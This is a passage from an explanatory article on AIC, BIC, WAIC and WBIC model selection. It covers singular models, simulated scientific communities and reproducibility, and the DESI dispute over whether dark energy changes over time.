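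The second case shows that some parameters can add more prediction error than others. Findley generated a series in which each value is uncorrelated with the three before it, though it does depend on earlier ones. One candidate model predicts from the value two steps back, and the other from the values one and three steps back. None of these values helps, so the models' prediction errors differ only because of the error from estimating useless coefficients.

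For one such series, the coefficient in the one-coefficient model added 26.3 units to the total squared error, while those in the two-coefficient model added 2.9 and 2.4. Since each coefficient improves the fit to the observed data by as much as it harms prediction, the correct penalties would be about 53 points for the smaller model and 11 for the larger. BIC selects the smaller model, which is worse, with probability tending to one. AIC also does poorly, selecting the better model only 17% of the time. Of 1,000 randomly generated processes, 577 allowed a counterexample of this kind.

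Findley also worked out when AIC and BIC can disagree in large samples. If one of two wrong models fits better in the limit, its advantage grows in proportion to n and both criteria choose it. If two models fit equally well but make different predictions, chance differences in fit outgrow both penalties, and each model is chosen about half the time. The criteria can keep disagreeing only if the two models' predictions become the same. Findley concluded that BIC's successes need an explanation that does not assume one of the candidate models is correct, not that BIC is useless.

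### Singular models

A model is regular if different parameter values always give different distributions and the likelihood curves downward in every direction around its peak. Otherwise it is singular. One singular model describes waiting times in which a share w of events occur at one rate and the rest at another. If the two rates are equal, changing w does not change the distribution, and if w is 1, the second rate has no effect. At these parameter values the likelihood has flat ridges instead of a single peak, so the approximations behind the AIC and BIC penalties fail.

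*A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) lists neural networks, mixtures and hidden Markov models among singular models. Models used to find hidden structure in data tend to be singular.

*Information-based inference for singular models and finite sample sizes*, by LaMont and Wiggins, gives an example in which AIC and BIC both penalize the true model too heavily. They simulated 100 waiting times from a mixture with rates 1, 2, 3 and 5, and compared a one-rate model with a four-rate model. The four-rate model has seven free parameters: four rates and three shares. The table gives the penalties on the deviance scale.

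| | One rate (k = 1) | Four rates (k = 7) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct penalty for prediction | 3.5 | 6.7 | 3.1 |
| AIC | 2 | 14 | 12 |
| BIC | 4.6 | 32.2 | 27.6 |

The model with four rates lowered the deviance by 10.6 on average, well above the 3.1 it needed to predict better. With 100 observations, the four rates are hard to tell apart, so the extra parameters add much less flexibility than you would expect from their number. AIC selected the true model in 36% of runs and BIC in 2%.

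The one-rate model's penalty is also wrong, because that model is misspecified. The variance of an exponential distribution equals its squared mean, but the variance of these waiting times is 1.77 times their squared mean. This ratio is the trace of H, and doubling it gives the 3.5 in the table. AIC therefore penalizes the small model too little and the large one too much, and both errors favor the small model.

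LaMont and Wiggins proposed a criterion based on how much better each model would fit the data used to estimate it than new data, calculated by assuming the fitted model is true and using simulation if necessary. The criterion selected the true model in 81% of runs. The models it selected had an average KL divergence from the truth of 2.17, compared with 4.02 for AIC and 5.24 for BIC. The comparison left out models with two or three rates, which might have predicted as well with fewer parameters.

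### When the count is too low

Singular models can also need a heavier penalty than their number of parameters suggests. LaMont and Wiggins consider a model in which only one mean on a list may differ from zero, and it could be any of them. The model has one adjustable number, but fitting it means picking the largest deviation on the list. If the list has 100 means and all are zero, the correct penalty is about 15 points, compared with 2 under AIC and 4.6 under BIC.

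The same problem arose when they described a seasonal signal as a sum of waves. When they added waves in order of frequency, the parameter count measured complexity accurately, and AIC predicted better than BIC. When they always added the largest remaining wave next, AIC kept including waves that were mostly noise, and BIC did better. The possible waves were the same in both cases, so the right penalty depended on how the analyst searched among them.

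### WAIC and WBIC

Watanabe developed replacements for AIC and BIC that do not rely on a single peak. Both replacements use the posterior distribution, which describes how probable each parameter value is given the data.

The widely applicable information criterion, from Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, is

WAIC = T + V/n

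- T is minus the average, over the n observations, of the log of the probability that the model gives each observation after averaging over the posterior.
- V is the sum, over the observations, of the posterior variance of each one's log-likelihood.

Multiplying WAIC by 2n puts it on the same scale as AIC, with V in place of k. WAIC's expected value matches the expected loss on new data up to an error smaller than 1/n. In large samples, WAIC is equivalent to Bayesian cross-validation that leaves out one observation at a time.

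Schwarz's approximation to the marginal likelihood has k/2 as the coefficient of log n. Watanabe replaces k/2 with λ, the real log canonical threshold, which measures how quickly the well-fitting region of the parameter space shrinks as data accumulate. This threshold equals k/2 in a regular model, but it is smaller in a singular model if the prior does not vanish at the best parameter values.

Since λ depends on the unknown truth, an analyst cannot simply insert it into BIC. The widely applicable Bayesian information criterion avoids the need to know it:

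WBIC = posterior average of minus the log-likelihood, with the likelihood raised to the power 1/log n in the posterior

WBIC is on half the scale of BIC. Watanabe tested it on regressions with six predictors and six responses, in which the responses depended on only three combinations of the predictors. WBIC selected the correct number of combinations in all 100 data sets of 500 observations each.

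Both results hold for large samples. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) adds that the theory's technical conditions must often be checked after a change of parameters.

### Which way the errors push

AIC and BIC penalize parameters too little when the data are more variable than the model assumes, which favors complex models, and too much when the data are less variable, which favors simple ones. This error affects AIC at every sample size. In the example where the true variance is 4 but the model assumes 1, AIC includes an unnecessary mean parameter 48% of the time, compared with 15.7% when the assumed variance is correct. BIC includes it 28% of the time at n = 100 and 13% at n = 10,000, because its penalty grows with log n while the correction needed for the wrong variance stays fixed.

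In a singular model, the error in BIC's penalty grows with log n. In Watanabe's regressions, allowing six combinations of the predictors instead of the true three should raise the penalty by about 7 log n, but BIC raises it by 9 log n. The excess is 12 points at n = 500 and 18 at n = 10,000. The larger penalty does no harm there because the smaller model is true, but in the mixture a similar excess made BIC reject the true model.

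Watanabe notes that the lower penalties of WAIC and WBIC allow a larger model with better predictions, which helps when no finite model is true, but also make a small true model harder to identify. To identify a small true model, he recommends Jeffreys' prior, which is zero at the singular points and makes λ at least k/2. An analyst who corrects the parameter count therefore still has to decide whether a small true model is likely to exist.

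## From single comparisons to scientific consensus

The error rates calculated so far are for one analyst with one data set. In a working field, someone else soon proposes a rival model, collects new data and compares again. *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework* (Devezer, Nardin and colleagues, 2019) simulated such a community, once with AIC and once with BIC, and measured how often its accepted model was the true one. When the true model was simple, the community stayed with it much longer under BIC than under AIC. AIC did better when the true model was complex and the data were moderately noisy.

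### How the simulated community works

At any moment the community has one consensus model. Each step is an experiment:

1. The simulation picks a scientist at random.
2. The scientist proposes a rival model.
3. The true model generates 100 new observations.
4. The scientist scores both models on these observations, and the model with the better score becomes the consensus.

The community keeps no record of earlier data or results, so a model that has won fifty comparisons in a row is still replaced if it loses the next one. The scientists are otherwise ideal. They don't make measurement errors or hide unwelcome results, and the true model is always among the candidates.

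The candidates are linear regressions on x1 and up to two other variables. They may also contain interactions, which are products of variables that let the effect of one variable depend on another. A model with an interaction must also contain the variables in it and any simpler interactions among them. This leaves 14 models, ranging from x1 alone to a model with seven predictors (three variables, three two-way interactions and one three-way interaction).

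Four kinds of scientist propose models in different ways:

- A theory tester adds one variable to the consensus or removes one, along with its interactions.
- A maverick ignores the consensus and picks any of the 14 models with equal probability.
- A boundary tester adds an interaction, to check whether the known effects hold under all conditions.
- A replicator repeats the previous experiment, with the same two models and new data.

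In most of the communities, 99% of the scientists were of one kind, and in a mixed community all kinds were equally common. Devezer and colleagues also varied the noise, setting the ratio of noise variance to the expected response at 1:4, 1:1 or 4:1.

They measured four things:

- the share of time the true model spends as the consensus
- its stickiness, which is the probability that it is still the consensus after the next experiment
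- the number of experiments before the community first reaches it
- the rate of reproducibility, or how often a replication leaves the consensus unchanged

### From win probabilities to long-run shares

Without replicators, the next consensus depends only on the current one, which makes the process a Markov chain. The probability of moving from model i to model j is a product:

P(i to j) = P(a scientist proposes j when i is the consensus) × P(j beats i on new data)

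If scientists can propose any model as an alternative to any other, the share of time the community spends holding each model settles at a fixed value, whichever model it started with.

Suppose the truth has five predictors: the three variables and two of the two-way interactions. If its effects are strong, only two of the other models can beat it, one with one superfluous parameter and one with two. Under AIC, the probabilities calculated earlier are:

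- The model with one extra parameter beats the true model 15.7% of the time.
- The model with two extra parameters beats the true model 13.5% of the time.
- The model with two extra parameters beats the model with one 15.7% of the time.

In the long run, the community must leave each model as often as it arrives there. If scientists propose all models equally often, the community under AIC therefore spends about 74% of its time on the true model, 18% on the model with one extra parameter and 8% on the model with two. For the true model, departures are proportional to 74.4 × (0.157 + 0.135) and arrivals to 18.1 × 0.843 + 7.6 × 0.865, and both come to about 21.8. Under BIC with 100 observations, the shares are 96%, 4% and less than 1%.

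After a million experiments, the consensus under AIC is still wrong 26% of the time, because each decision uses only the latest 100 observations. An analyst who compared all three models on a single set of 100 observations would do slightly better, choosing a wrong model 21% of the time.

A high stickiness can hide this. With 14 equally likely proposals, most experiments test the true model against a rival that has no chance of winning. The true model's stickiness is therefore about 98%, and it stays in place for 48 experiments on average. But once it has lost, the community needs about 16 experiments to return to it, because most proposals are again useless. Devezer and colleagues also found that at low noise the true model was very sticky, yet the community still spent a considerable part of its time at false models.

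### Simple and complex truths

The appendices to the preprint *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework* (Devezer, Nardin and colleagues, 2018) give the shares for each possible true model. The next table shows how much time a mixed community without replicators spent at the true model when the noise equaled the signal.

| True model | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| x1 alone | 26% | 72% |
| Two variables | 25% | 49% |
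| Two variables and their interaction | 42–43% | 61–63% |
| Three variables | 16% | 25% |
| Three variables, one interaction | 20–22% | 24–26% |
| Three variables, two interactions | 25–26% | 22–23% |
| Three variables, three interactions | 33% | 23% |
| All seven predictors | 63% | 31% |

Each number is the share for the model the community visited most, so it is the true model's share only if the true model was visited most. According to the caption, it was for all 14 true models under BIC and for 13 under AIC. The exception is almost certainly the true model with three two-way interactions, where two models tie at 33% under AIC, so the figure in the table is correct whichever of the two is true.

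BIC led when the true model had up to four predictors, and AIC led when it had five or more. The same reversal occurred for a single analyst with ten candidate predictors. At low noise, BIC's lead extended further, to each of the 12 simplest true models. It led by 74% to 26% when the true model was x1 alone, while AIC led by 98% to 93% for the most complex true model. At the highest noise level, a mixed community spent most of its time at false models, except when it used BIC and the true model was x1 alone.

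The results at the two ends of the table follow from the design. Every candidate contains x1, so when the true model contains only x1, all 13 rivals are too large, and the stricter criterion does better in every comparison with the true model. When the true model contains all seven predictors, every rival is too small, and the more lenient criterion does better. The simulation was needed only to find where the advantage switches between these ends.

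The case where the simplest model is true also tests the simulation. The only possible mistake is then to add a needless parameter, and the noise level should make no difference, because the parameter's estimate and its standard error grow together as noise increases. In the mixed community, x1 alone had a share of 26% under AIC at all three noise levels, and 74%, 72% and 73% under BIC.

Where the crossover falls depends partly on how Devezer and colleagues chose the effects. They drew the true coefficients at random, all positive and adding up to 1. The average coefficient falls from 1 when the true model has one predictor to 1/7 when it has seven, and the smallest of the seven averages about 1/49. A complex true model in this simulation therefore always has weak effects, a combination that favors AIC. If coefficients had stayed the same size as predictors were added, BIC would have missed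 fewer of them, and its lead would probably have extended to more complex true models.

The number of parameters also matters less than the number of larger models that scientists can propose. Two of the true models in the table have three predictors each. The one with three variables is contained in eight larger candidates, and the one with two variables and their interaction is contained in five. This helps explain why, under AIC, the community spent only 16% of its time at the first kind of true model and 43% at the second.

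Devezer and colleagues, citing Lv and Liu, link the criterion's effect to misspecification because many of the comparisons are between two false models. Misspecification may contribute to the result, but the crossover doesn't require it, since it also appears in calculations where the only candidates are the true model and larger or smaller versions of it.

### How boundary testers make overfitting worse

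A criterion only compares the models that scientists propose, so biased proposals can magnify its errors. The table gives the average time at the true model across all 14 true models, with low noise and no replicators.

| Community | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly theory testers | 47% | 67% |
| Mostly mavericks | 41% | 72% |
| Mostly boundary testers | 25% | 48% |
| Mixed | 36% | 62% |

Boundary testers nearly always compare the consensus model with a larger one. Each such comparison can add an unnecessary interaction to the consensus, and few later comparisons can remove it. Under AIC, four of the 14 true models were not among the three models that this community visited most.

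When the true model has three two-way interactions, only one candidate is larger, and this case shows how strong the effect can be. In the version without replicators, scientists sometimes depart from their usual strategy, so any model can be proposed from any other. By the formula in the preprint, when the true model is the current one, a boundary tester proposes the larger model half the time. When the larger model is the current one, no interaction is left to add, so the boundary tester picks at random from all 14 models and proposes the true one only one time in 14. A boundary tester is therefore seven times as likely to propose the overfitted model against the true one as the reverse.

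If the true effects are strong, the community would then hold the true model 43% of the time under standard AIC, compared with 84% if scientists proposed both models equally often. Under BIC, the figures are 81% and 97%. The biased proposals make a much bigger difference under AIC because the false model wins 15.7% of its comparisons, compared with 3.2% under BIC, so it gains more from being proposed seven times as often.

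Boundary testing is a common and sensible way to develop a theory, and Devezer and colleagues call its poor performance striking. But their simulated boundary tester never proposes removing an interaction, even one the community accepted by mistake. A real scientist who tests boundary conditions would presumably also propose dropping an interaction that later data failed to support.

The bias can even help when noise is high. At the highest noise level, theory testers and mavericks often ended up with models that lacked real terms. The boundary testers' preference for larger models partly offset this problem, and they reached the true model fastest of the four communities. Under AIC, the true model was among the boundary testers' three most visited models for all 14 choices of true model, though they still spent little time at it.

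### When replicators join

Replicators make the next experiment depend on the previous one, so Devezer and colleagues switched from calculating long-run shares to simulating the community step by step. They simulated every combination of three true models (with two, four and six predictors), three noise levels, five communities and both criteria. They ran each of these 90 combinations 100 times, with 11,000 experiments per run, and discarded the first 1,000 experiments of each run except when measuring the time to discovery.

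| | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| Median time at the true model | 19.83% | 27.05% |
| Interquartile range, in percentage points | 33.80 | 66.03 |

BIC has the higher median, but its results are spread almost twice as widely as AIC's. It did well when noise was low and with the simplest of the three true models. As noise or complexity increased, its lead disappeared and its results varied more than AIC's. The medians also depend on the mix of conditions. A larger share of simple true models or less noise would have widened BIC's lead, and a larger share of complex ones would probably have removed it.

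In these runs, theory testers and boundary testers never departed from their strategies, and this slowed discovery far more than the choice of criterion did. The community of boundary testers took a median of about 1,590 experiments to reach the true model. When Devezer and colleagues let these scientists occasionally propose other kinds of models, the median fell to 18, close to the mavericks' 16. A boundary tester who only adds interactions cannot move from a large model to a smaller true one, so the community has to wait for one of its few other scientists to do so.

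The mixed community was never the worst on any of the four measures, and its results varied little between conditions. Devezer and colleagues compare it to a diversified investment portfolio. A quarter of its members in their simulation are mavericks, who can propose any model at any time, and their presence alone prevents the long delays.

### Reproducible results that are not true

In the simulation, communities of boundary testers reproduced almost all their results but spent little time at the true model. They kept comparing pairs of false models that differed greatly, so the same model in each pair won nearly every time. Replication, which scientists often treat as a sign that a result is true, therefore did not show that these communities had found the true model.

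The choice of criterion can have the same effect. If one model beats another with probability w, two independent experiments select the same model with probability w² + (1 − w)², whichever model is true. The table applies this formula to one doubtful coefficient with 100 observations.

| True coefficient | Criterion | Right model wins | Two experiments agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | AIC | 84% | 73% |
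| Zero | BIC | 97% | 94% |
| One standard error | AIC | 35% | 55% |
| One standard error | BIC | 13% | 78% |

BIC is more reproducible than AIC both when the coefficient is zero and when there is a weak real effect. When the coefficient is zero, BIC is also more accurate, but when there is a weak effect, it is more reproducible because it misses the effect more consistently. A field that judged its methods by how often results replicate would prefer BIC in both cases.

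Devezer and colleagues also prove that the rate of reproducibility has no causal effect on which model the community ends up accepting. Suppose a rival model beats the consensus with probability w. Whatever the first experiment finds, the replicator compares the same two models again, and the new result alone decides the consensus. The rival therefore ends up as the consensus with probability w, just as it would without the first experiment.

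The proof depends on the rule that the latest result always overrides earlier ones. If a successful replication made a model harder to displace, replications would affect the consensus. The authors acknowledge that their replicator provides information about the process but does not add to scientific knowledge.

Reproducibility can still be correlated with truth within a single community. The rank correlation between the rate of reproducibility and time at the true model was 0.69 for mavericks, 0.59 for the mixed community, 0.41 for replicators, 0.35 for theory testers and −0.06 for boundary testers. Across all simulations, it was −0.02. A higher rate is thus some evidence of truth in a community whose scientists search widely, but one cannot use it to compare communities that search in different ways.

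In *Openness and Reproducibility*, the same four researchers (Baumgaertner, Devezer and colleagues, 2018) distinguish reliability, auditability, replicability and reproducibility, and work out which parts of an experiment scientists must report or repeat to achieve each. By their account, biased methods or instruments can also produce false results that replicate well.

Two of them have since questioned whether anyone can measure a field's replication rate properly. The simulated replicator repeats an experiment exactly, with data from the same true process, but Buzbas and Devezer (2026) argue in *The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not Replicable" Is Not Itself Scientifically Replicable* that real replications rarely do this. They show that if the underlying rate varies even slightly, more replications cannot remove all the uncertainty in the estimate of its average. If each experiment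 has its own rate, a list of successes and failures contains no information about how much those rates differ.

### Which version of AIC the shares fit

The preprint's appendices print the two criteria in forms that differ by factors of two. On the deviance scale, they amount to the following.

| Place in the preprint | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the criteria | deviance + 4k | deviance + 2k log n |
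| General formula for the scores | deviance + 2k | deviance + 2k log n |
| Difference between two scores | deviance + k | deviance + k log n |

Devezer and colleagues derive the win probabilities from the formula in the last line. They print it only for BIC, in its standard form. The AIC entry, which has half of AIC's usual penalty, follows from their instruction to replace 2k log n with 2k. The description of the algorithm gives another version, with the sign of the log-likelihood reversed. Taken literally, that version would reward poor fit, so at least some of these discrepancies must be misprints.

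We can use the reported shares to test which version the simulation used. Mavericks propose all models equally often, so the earlier calculation applies to them almost exactly. The table compares the results of that calculation with the shares reported for mavericks at low noise.

| Truth | Model | Standard AIC | Halved penalty | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five predictors | True model | 74% | 49% | 49–51% |
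| Five predictors | One extra parameter | 18% | 30% | 26–29% |
| Five predictors | Two extra parameters | 8% | 21% | 19% |
| x1 alone | True model | 37% | 11% | 20% |

The halved penalty fits the results for true models with five predictors well, unlike the standard one. A doubled penalty, as in the printed definition, would fit even worse, giving the true model a share of about 94%. But when the true model contains only x1, the reported share lies between the values calculated with the standard and halved penalties. This calculation includes all 13 larger models and treats their unnecessary terms as independent. BIC's standard formula also fails to match here, giving about 90% when the reported share is 75%.

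No printed version accounts for all the percentages, so they are best treated as specific to this simulation, not as estimates of how AIC and BIC affect real fields. The direction of the interaction is more reliable. When the true model contains only x1, the standard formulas also give BIC a large lead, 90% against 37%. When the true model is complex, a halved penalty would have improved AIC's results by making it less likely to drop weak real terms. With the standard penalty, AIC's lead there would probably be smaller, and AIC might overtake BIC only at a higher level of complexity.

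### What memory and pooled data would change

Devezer and colleagues call their community's lack of memory unsatisfactory and ask readers to interpret the results carefully because of it. They considered letting scientists keep a tally of past wins, but found no obvious rule for when a rival should replace the accepted model. If the two models have each won once and the rival wins the third comparison, the community could reasonably switch or wait.

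To see how much such a rule can matter, suppose there are only two models, which differ by one coefficient, and a rival must win twice in a row on new data to replace the consensus. The table gives the share of time that the consensus is the true model, with 100 observations per experiment.

| True coefficient | Criterion | One win needed | Two wins needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | AIC | 84% | 97% |
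| Zero | BIC | 97% | 99.9% |
| Two standard errors | AIC | 72% | 87% |
| Two standard errors | BIC | 44% | 39% |

Requiring a second win before the consensus changes helps whichever model wins more than half of its comparisons. It removes most of AIC's overfitting and makes BIC's underfitting slightly worse. With this rule, a community using AIC would do nearly as well as one using BIC when there is no effect, and far better when the effect is weak. BIC's advantage when the true model is simple therefore depends partly on letting one lucky result overturn the consensus.

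Pooling the data would instead favor BIC. After 100 experiments, the community would have 10,000 observations. BIC's chance of accepting a needless parameter would fall from 3.2% to 0.2%, while AIC's would stay the same. An effect of two standard errors would grow to 20 standard errors, too large for either criterion to miss. BIC would then do better for almost any fixed truth with at least one needless candidate. AIC does better for complex truths in the simulation because no decision uses more than 100 observations.

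Real fields fall between these cases. In some, researchers combine decades of measurements in a single analysis, while in others each laboratory analyzes its own small sample. Some newer systems and simulations accumulate data. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents propose and criticize psychological models. The system fits every model to all the data collected so far and can carry several models, rather than a single consensus, forward to the next experiment. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (2026) simulates scientists who adopt theories from one another, and those theories are ranked by their average error on the data the whole community has collected.

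Scientists can also share conclusions without sharing data. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (2026) simulates the choice between two theories of combustion, one based on oxygen and the other on phlogiston, a substance that burning materials were once thought to release. Some scientists observe gases and others observe masses. When they exchanged only predictions and uncertainties, the gas observers favored phlogiston and the mass observers favored oxygen. The mass observers had strong evidence for oxygen, but the gas observers came to favor it only if the mass observers also communicated how well each theory was supported. The simulated scientists in Devezer and colleagues' work share even less, since each inherits only the name of the current winner, not the margin by which it won.

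## A current case: is dark energy changing over time?

Unlike the simulated scientists, cosmologists pool their data, but they still disagree about whether dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, changes over time. The dispute is between two nested models that differ by two parameters, and AIC and BIC often select different models from the same data.

### The two models and the data

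The standard model of cosmology, ΛCDM, explains the acceleration by a cosmological constant, a form of energy whose density stays the same as space expands. Physicists describe dark energy by w, its pressure divided by its energy density. A cosmological constant has w = −1. If w is above −1, the density falls as space expands, and if w is below −1, it rises. The rival model lets w change:

w = w0 + wa(1 − a)

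Here a is the size of the universe relative to today. Setting w0 to −1 and wa to 0 gives the cosmological constant, so ΛCDM is nested in the evolving model. The two models share six other parameters, such as the density of ordinary matter. *Examining the Linear and Quadratic Dark Energy Parameterizations with DESI DR2* (Mangang, Singh and Devi, 2026) estimates w0 at −0.84 and wa at −0.62 from one combination of data. These values put w at about −1.15 when the universe was half its present size and −0.84 now, so dark energy would have grown denser at first and would now be thinning out.

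The tests combine three kinds of data:

- **Galaxy distances.** The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) maps galaxies and quasars, more than 14 million of them in its second data release. Sound waves in the early universe left a preferred distance between galaxies, which serves as a ruler. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2025), in *Dynamical Dark Energy and the Unresolved Hubble Tension*, list the 13 distances that result: one for the nearest group of galaxies, and two (across and along the line of sight) for each of six ranges further away.
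- **Supernovae.** Exploding stars of type Ia have nearly the same true brightness, so their apparent brightness reveals their distance. The main catalogues in the dispute are Pantheon+, Union3 and DES-SN5YR, the last from the Dark Energy Survey.
- **The cosmic microwave background (CMB).** This radiation from the early universe fixes the length of the ruler and the density of matter.

The DESI team reported in 2025 that its distance measurements and the CMB together favor the evolving model at 3.1 sigma. *Probing dynamical dark energy with late-time data* (Xu, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) puts the figure at 2.8 sigma with Pantheon+ added, 3.8 with Union3 and 4.2 with DES-SN5YR.

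### What each criterion requires

Cosmologists treat their measurement errors as known, so the deviance equals the chi-squared statistic plus a constant. For the reason Maier gave, AIC then needs no small-sample correction, even with 13 data points. The evolving model has two extra parameters, so it has the better AIC if it lowers the deviance by more than 4, and the better BIC if it lowers the deviance by more than 2 log n.

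These thresholds can be converted to sigmas. If dark energy is constant, the probability of a drop of at least D is approximately e^(−D/2). For a drop of 12.5 this is 0.19%, equivalent to a 3.1-sigma deviation in a normal distribution. At BIC's threshold, the formula gives exactly 1/n, so BIC favors the evolving model when the p-value is below 1/n. For a 3.1-sigma result, this requires n to be below about 520.

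The trouble is that nobody has settled what n should count.

| Criterion | What n counts | Required drop | In sigmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | (not used) | 4 | 1.5 |
| BIC | 13 survey distances | 5.1 | 1.8 |
| BIC | 1,600 supernovae | 14.8 | 3.4 |
| BIC | 10,000 data points, mostly from the CMB | 18.4 | 3.9 |
| BIC | 14 million galaxies and quasars | 32.9 | 5.4 |

A drop of 12.5 exceeds the first two thresholds but not the rest. DESI's distances summarize data on 14 million objects. Counting distances instead of objects as data points lowers BIC's threshold from 33 to 5, even if the summary loses no information about dark energy. AIC's threshold stays the same because it doesn't depend on the number of data points.

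BIC's derivation assumes that each of the n observations adds about the same amount of information about the parameters. None of these counts meets that assumption. The CMB supplies most of the 10,000 data points, but by itself it constrains w0 and wa only weakly. Zhang, Xu and Chen find an uncertainty in w0 of 0.42 from the CMB alone and 0.05 once DESI and Pantheon+ are added.

One way to judge a choice of n is by the prior it implies. BIC's unit information prior is √n times as wide as the final uncertainty, which Mangang and colleagues put at 0.055 for w0 with Pantheon+. An n of 13 then implies a prior with a standard deviation of 0.2, which suits someone who expects any departure from −1 to be a few tenths at most. An n of 1,600 implies a standard deviation of 2.2. An n of 10,000 implies 5.5, which would make a w0 of −6 or +4 unsurprising, and few physicists would accept that.

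### Published AIC and BIC differences

Published comparisons use very different values of n. *Comparing LambdaCDM, wCDM, and w0waCDM models with DESI DR2 BAO* (2025) uses only DESI's distances and an outside estimate of the ruler's length, and its figures imply an n of 12. *Bound dark energy* (2025) calculates a separate BIC for each data set and also uses an n of 12 for the survey distances. Mangang and colleagues count every data point in the combined analysis.

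In the next table, positive differences favor the evolving model. (Mangang and colleagues print their AIC and BIC differences with opposite signs, which makes them easy to misread.)

| Source | Data | Drop | AIC difference | BIC difference | Implied n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Comparing LambdaCDM, wCDM, and w0waCDM models* | DESI, ruler length | 3.9 | −0.1 | −1.1 | 12 |
| Mangang and colleagues | DESI, CMB | 10.5 | +6.5 | −7.9 | 10,000 |
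| Mangang and colleagues | DESI, CMB, Pantheon+ | 8.6 | +4.6 | −10.1 | 12,000 |
| Mangang and colleagues | DESI, CMB, DES-SN5YR | 20.5 | +16.5 | +1.7 | 12,000 |

The criteria disagree in the second and third rows, but this depends on n. If n were 13, BIC would favor the evolving model by 5.4 points in the second row and 3.5 in the third.

The last row's BIC difference of 1.7 is barely larger than the numerical error in such calculations. Mangang and colleagues also fitted a model that specifies w by its values today and when the universe was two-thirds of its present size. Both versions make w a straight line in a, so they should fit equally well, yet their reported drops differ by up to 1.1 points. When Zhang, Xu and Chen use all their data, a model with an adjustable constant w fits 0.8 points worse than ΛCDM, which is nested in it. That would be impossible if the computer had found the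 best fit for both.

A third parameter, which lets w follow a parabola, lowers the deviance by at most a few more points. For all three data combinations, that model's BIC is worse than ΛCDM's by 6.4 to 16.3 points, while its AIC is still better.

### The full Bayesian comparison

BIC approximates the marginal likelihood, which cosmologists can calculate directly with only eight parameters. In *A Bayesian Perspective on Evidence for Evolving Dark Energy*, Ong, Yallup and Handley (2025) did this with nested sampling, an algorithm that numerically averages the likelihood over the prior. This requires no choice of n. The result is ln B, the logarithm of the ratio of the two marginal likelihoods, and a positive value favors the evolving model. The odds below assume that both models were equally probable beforehand.

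| Data | DESI team's drop | Significance | ln B | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DESI alone | 4.7 | 1.7 sigma | −1.47 | 4 to 1 for constant |
| DESI, CMB | 12.5 | 3.1 sigma | −0.57 | 1.8 to 1 for constant |
| DESI, CMB, Pantheon+ | 10.7 | 2.8 sigma | −1.70 | 5 to 1 for constant |
| DESI, CMB, Union3 | 17.4 | 3.8 sigma | +1.37 | 4 to 1 for evolving |
| DESI, CMB, DES-SN5YR | 21.0 | 4.2 sigma | +3.32 | 28 to 1 for evolving |

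The evolving model was preferred at 3.1 sigma, but the odds are now slightly against it. Zhang, Xu and Chen also obtained −1.70 for DESI, the CMB and Pantheon+, though their estimate of w0 from the same data is three standard errors from −1.

Ong and colleagues first suspected that the usual formula for converting a drop into sigmas might fail for a data set as small as DESI's 13 distances. They tested this in a longer paper, *The Bayesian view of DESI DR2* (Ong, Yallup and Handley, 2026), by simulating a million sets of DESI distances in a universe with constant dark energy. The p-value for DESI alone fell from 0.093 to 0.066, so the formula had slightly understated the significance. They now attribute the disagreement to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox, in which a wide prior on the extra parameters favors the smaller model.

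The prior is uniform, with w0 between −3 and 1 and wa between −3 and 2. DESI's team used the same ranges, as did Zhang, Xu and Chen, who call them "deliberately expansive". Wide ranges are sensible for estimating parameters, because their limits hardly affect the estimates, but they are less suitable for comparing models.

Ong and colleagues mention an independent analysis that restricted w0 to between −2 and 0. Halving the range would raise ln B by about 0.7, provided nearly all the values that fit well remain inside it. That is enough to turn −0.57 into a slight preference for the evolving model. The sign of ln B for DESI and the CMB is therefore weak evidence about dark energy, though no reasonable prior would turn this result into overwhelming evidence. Ong and colleagues use a bound under which a 3.1-sigma result supports odds of at most about 30 to 1 for a broad class of priors.

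Ong and colleagues consider the dependence on the prior a useful safeguard because it requires stronger data before anyone claims a discovery, and they compare it to the 5-sigma rule in particle physics. This is a reasonable argument for being strict about a claim that would overturn the standard model of cosmology, but it doesn't justify these particular prior ranges.

The Bayesian results also show which n would have made BIC accurate. Since 2 ln B equals the drop minus the penalty, the DESI team's drops imply penalties of about 14 points for the four combinations that include the CMB, which BIC gives when n is between about 900 and 1,500. The somewhat smaller drops found by Mangang and colleagues imply an n between about 300 and 1,000. Counting supernovae therefore comes fairly close by accident, while counting survey distances makes the penalty too small and counting everything makes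 it too large. For DESI, the CMB and Pantheon+, the BIC difference of −10.1 implies odds of about 160 to 1 for constant dark energy, compared with 5 to 1 in the full calculation.

### Errors in the supernova data

The strongest result in the table, from DES-SN5YR, would have persuaded users of AIC, of BIC with any n up to about 36,000, and of the full Bayesian comparison. It weakened after the Dark Energy Survey's team recalibrated its supernovae to fix a problem in the data and released a corrected catalogue, DES-Dovekie. Chaudhary, Sharma and colleagues (2025) report in *Probing departures from ΛCDM by late-time datasets* that the correction reduced the preference for evolving dark energy from 4.2 to 3.2 sigma, or from a drop of about 21 to one of about 13. The table below shows the effect on each criterion, again with positive numbers favoring the evolving model.

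| | Original calibration | Corrected calibration |
|---|---|---|
| AIC difference | +17.0 | +9.2 |
| BIC difference, n = 13 | +15.9 | +8.1 |
| BIC difference, n = 1,800 | +6.0 | −1.8 |
| BIC difference, n = 12,000 | +2.2 | −5.6 |
| ln B | +3.32 | −0.01 |

With the original calibration, the choice of criterion hardly mattered. The correction brought the result into the range where it does.

Ong and colleagues explain how a calibration error could look like changing dark energy. If dark energy is constant, the original supernova distances disagree with DESI's at 2.95 sigma, and the corrected ones disagree at 1.96 sigma. The evolving model's two extra parameters gave it enough freedom to fit both DESI's distances and the original supernova distances, including the error. AIC, BIC and the marginal likelihood all assume that the stated measurement errors are correct, so none of them can distinguish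 a calibration error from a change in dark energy.

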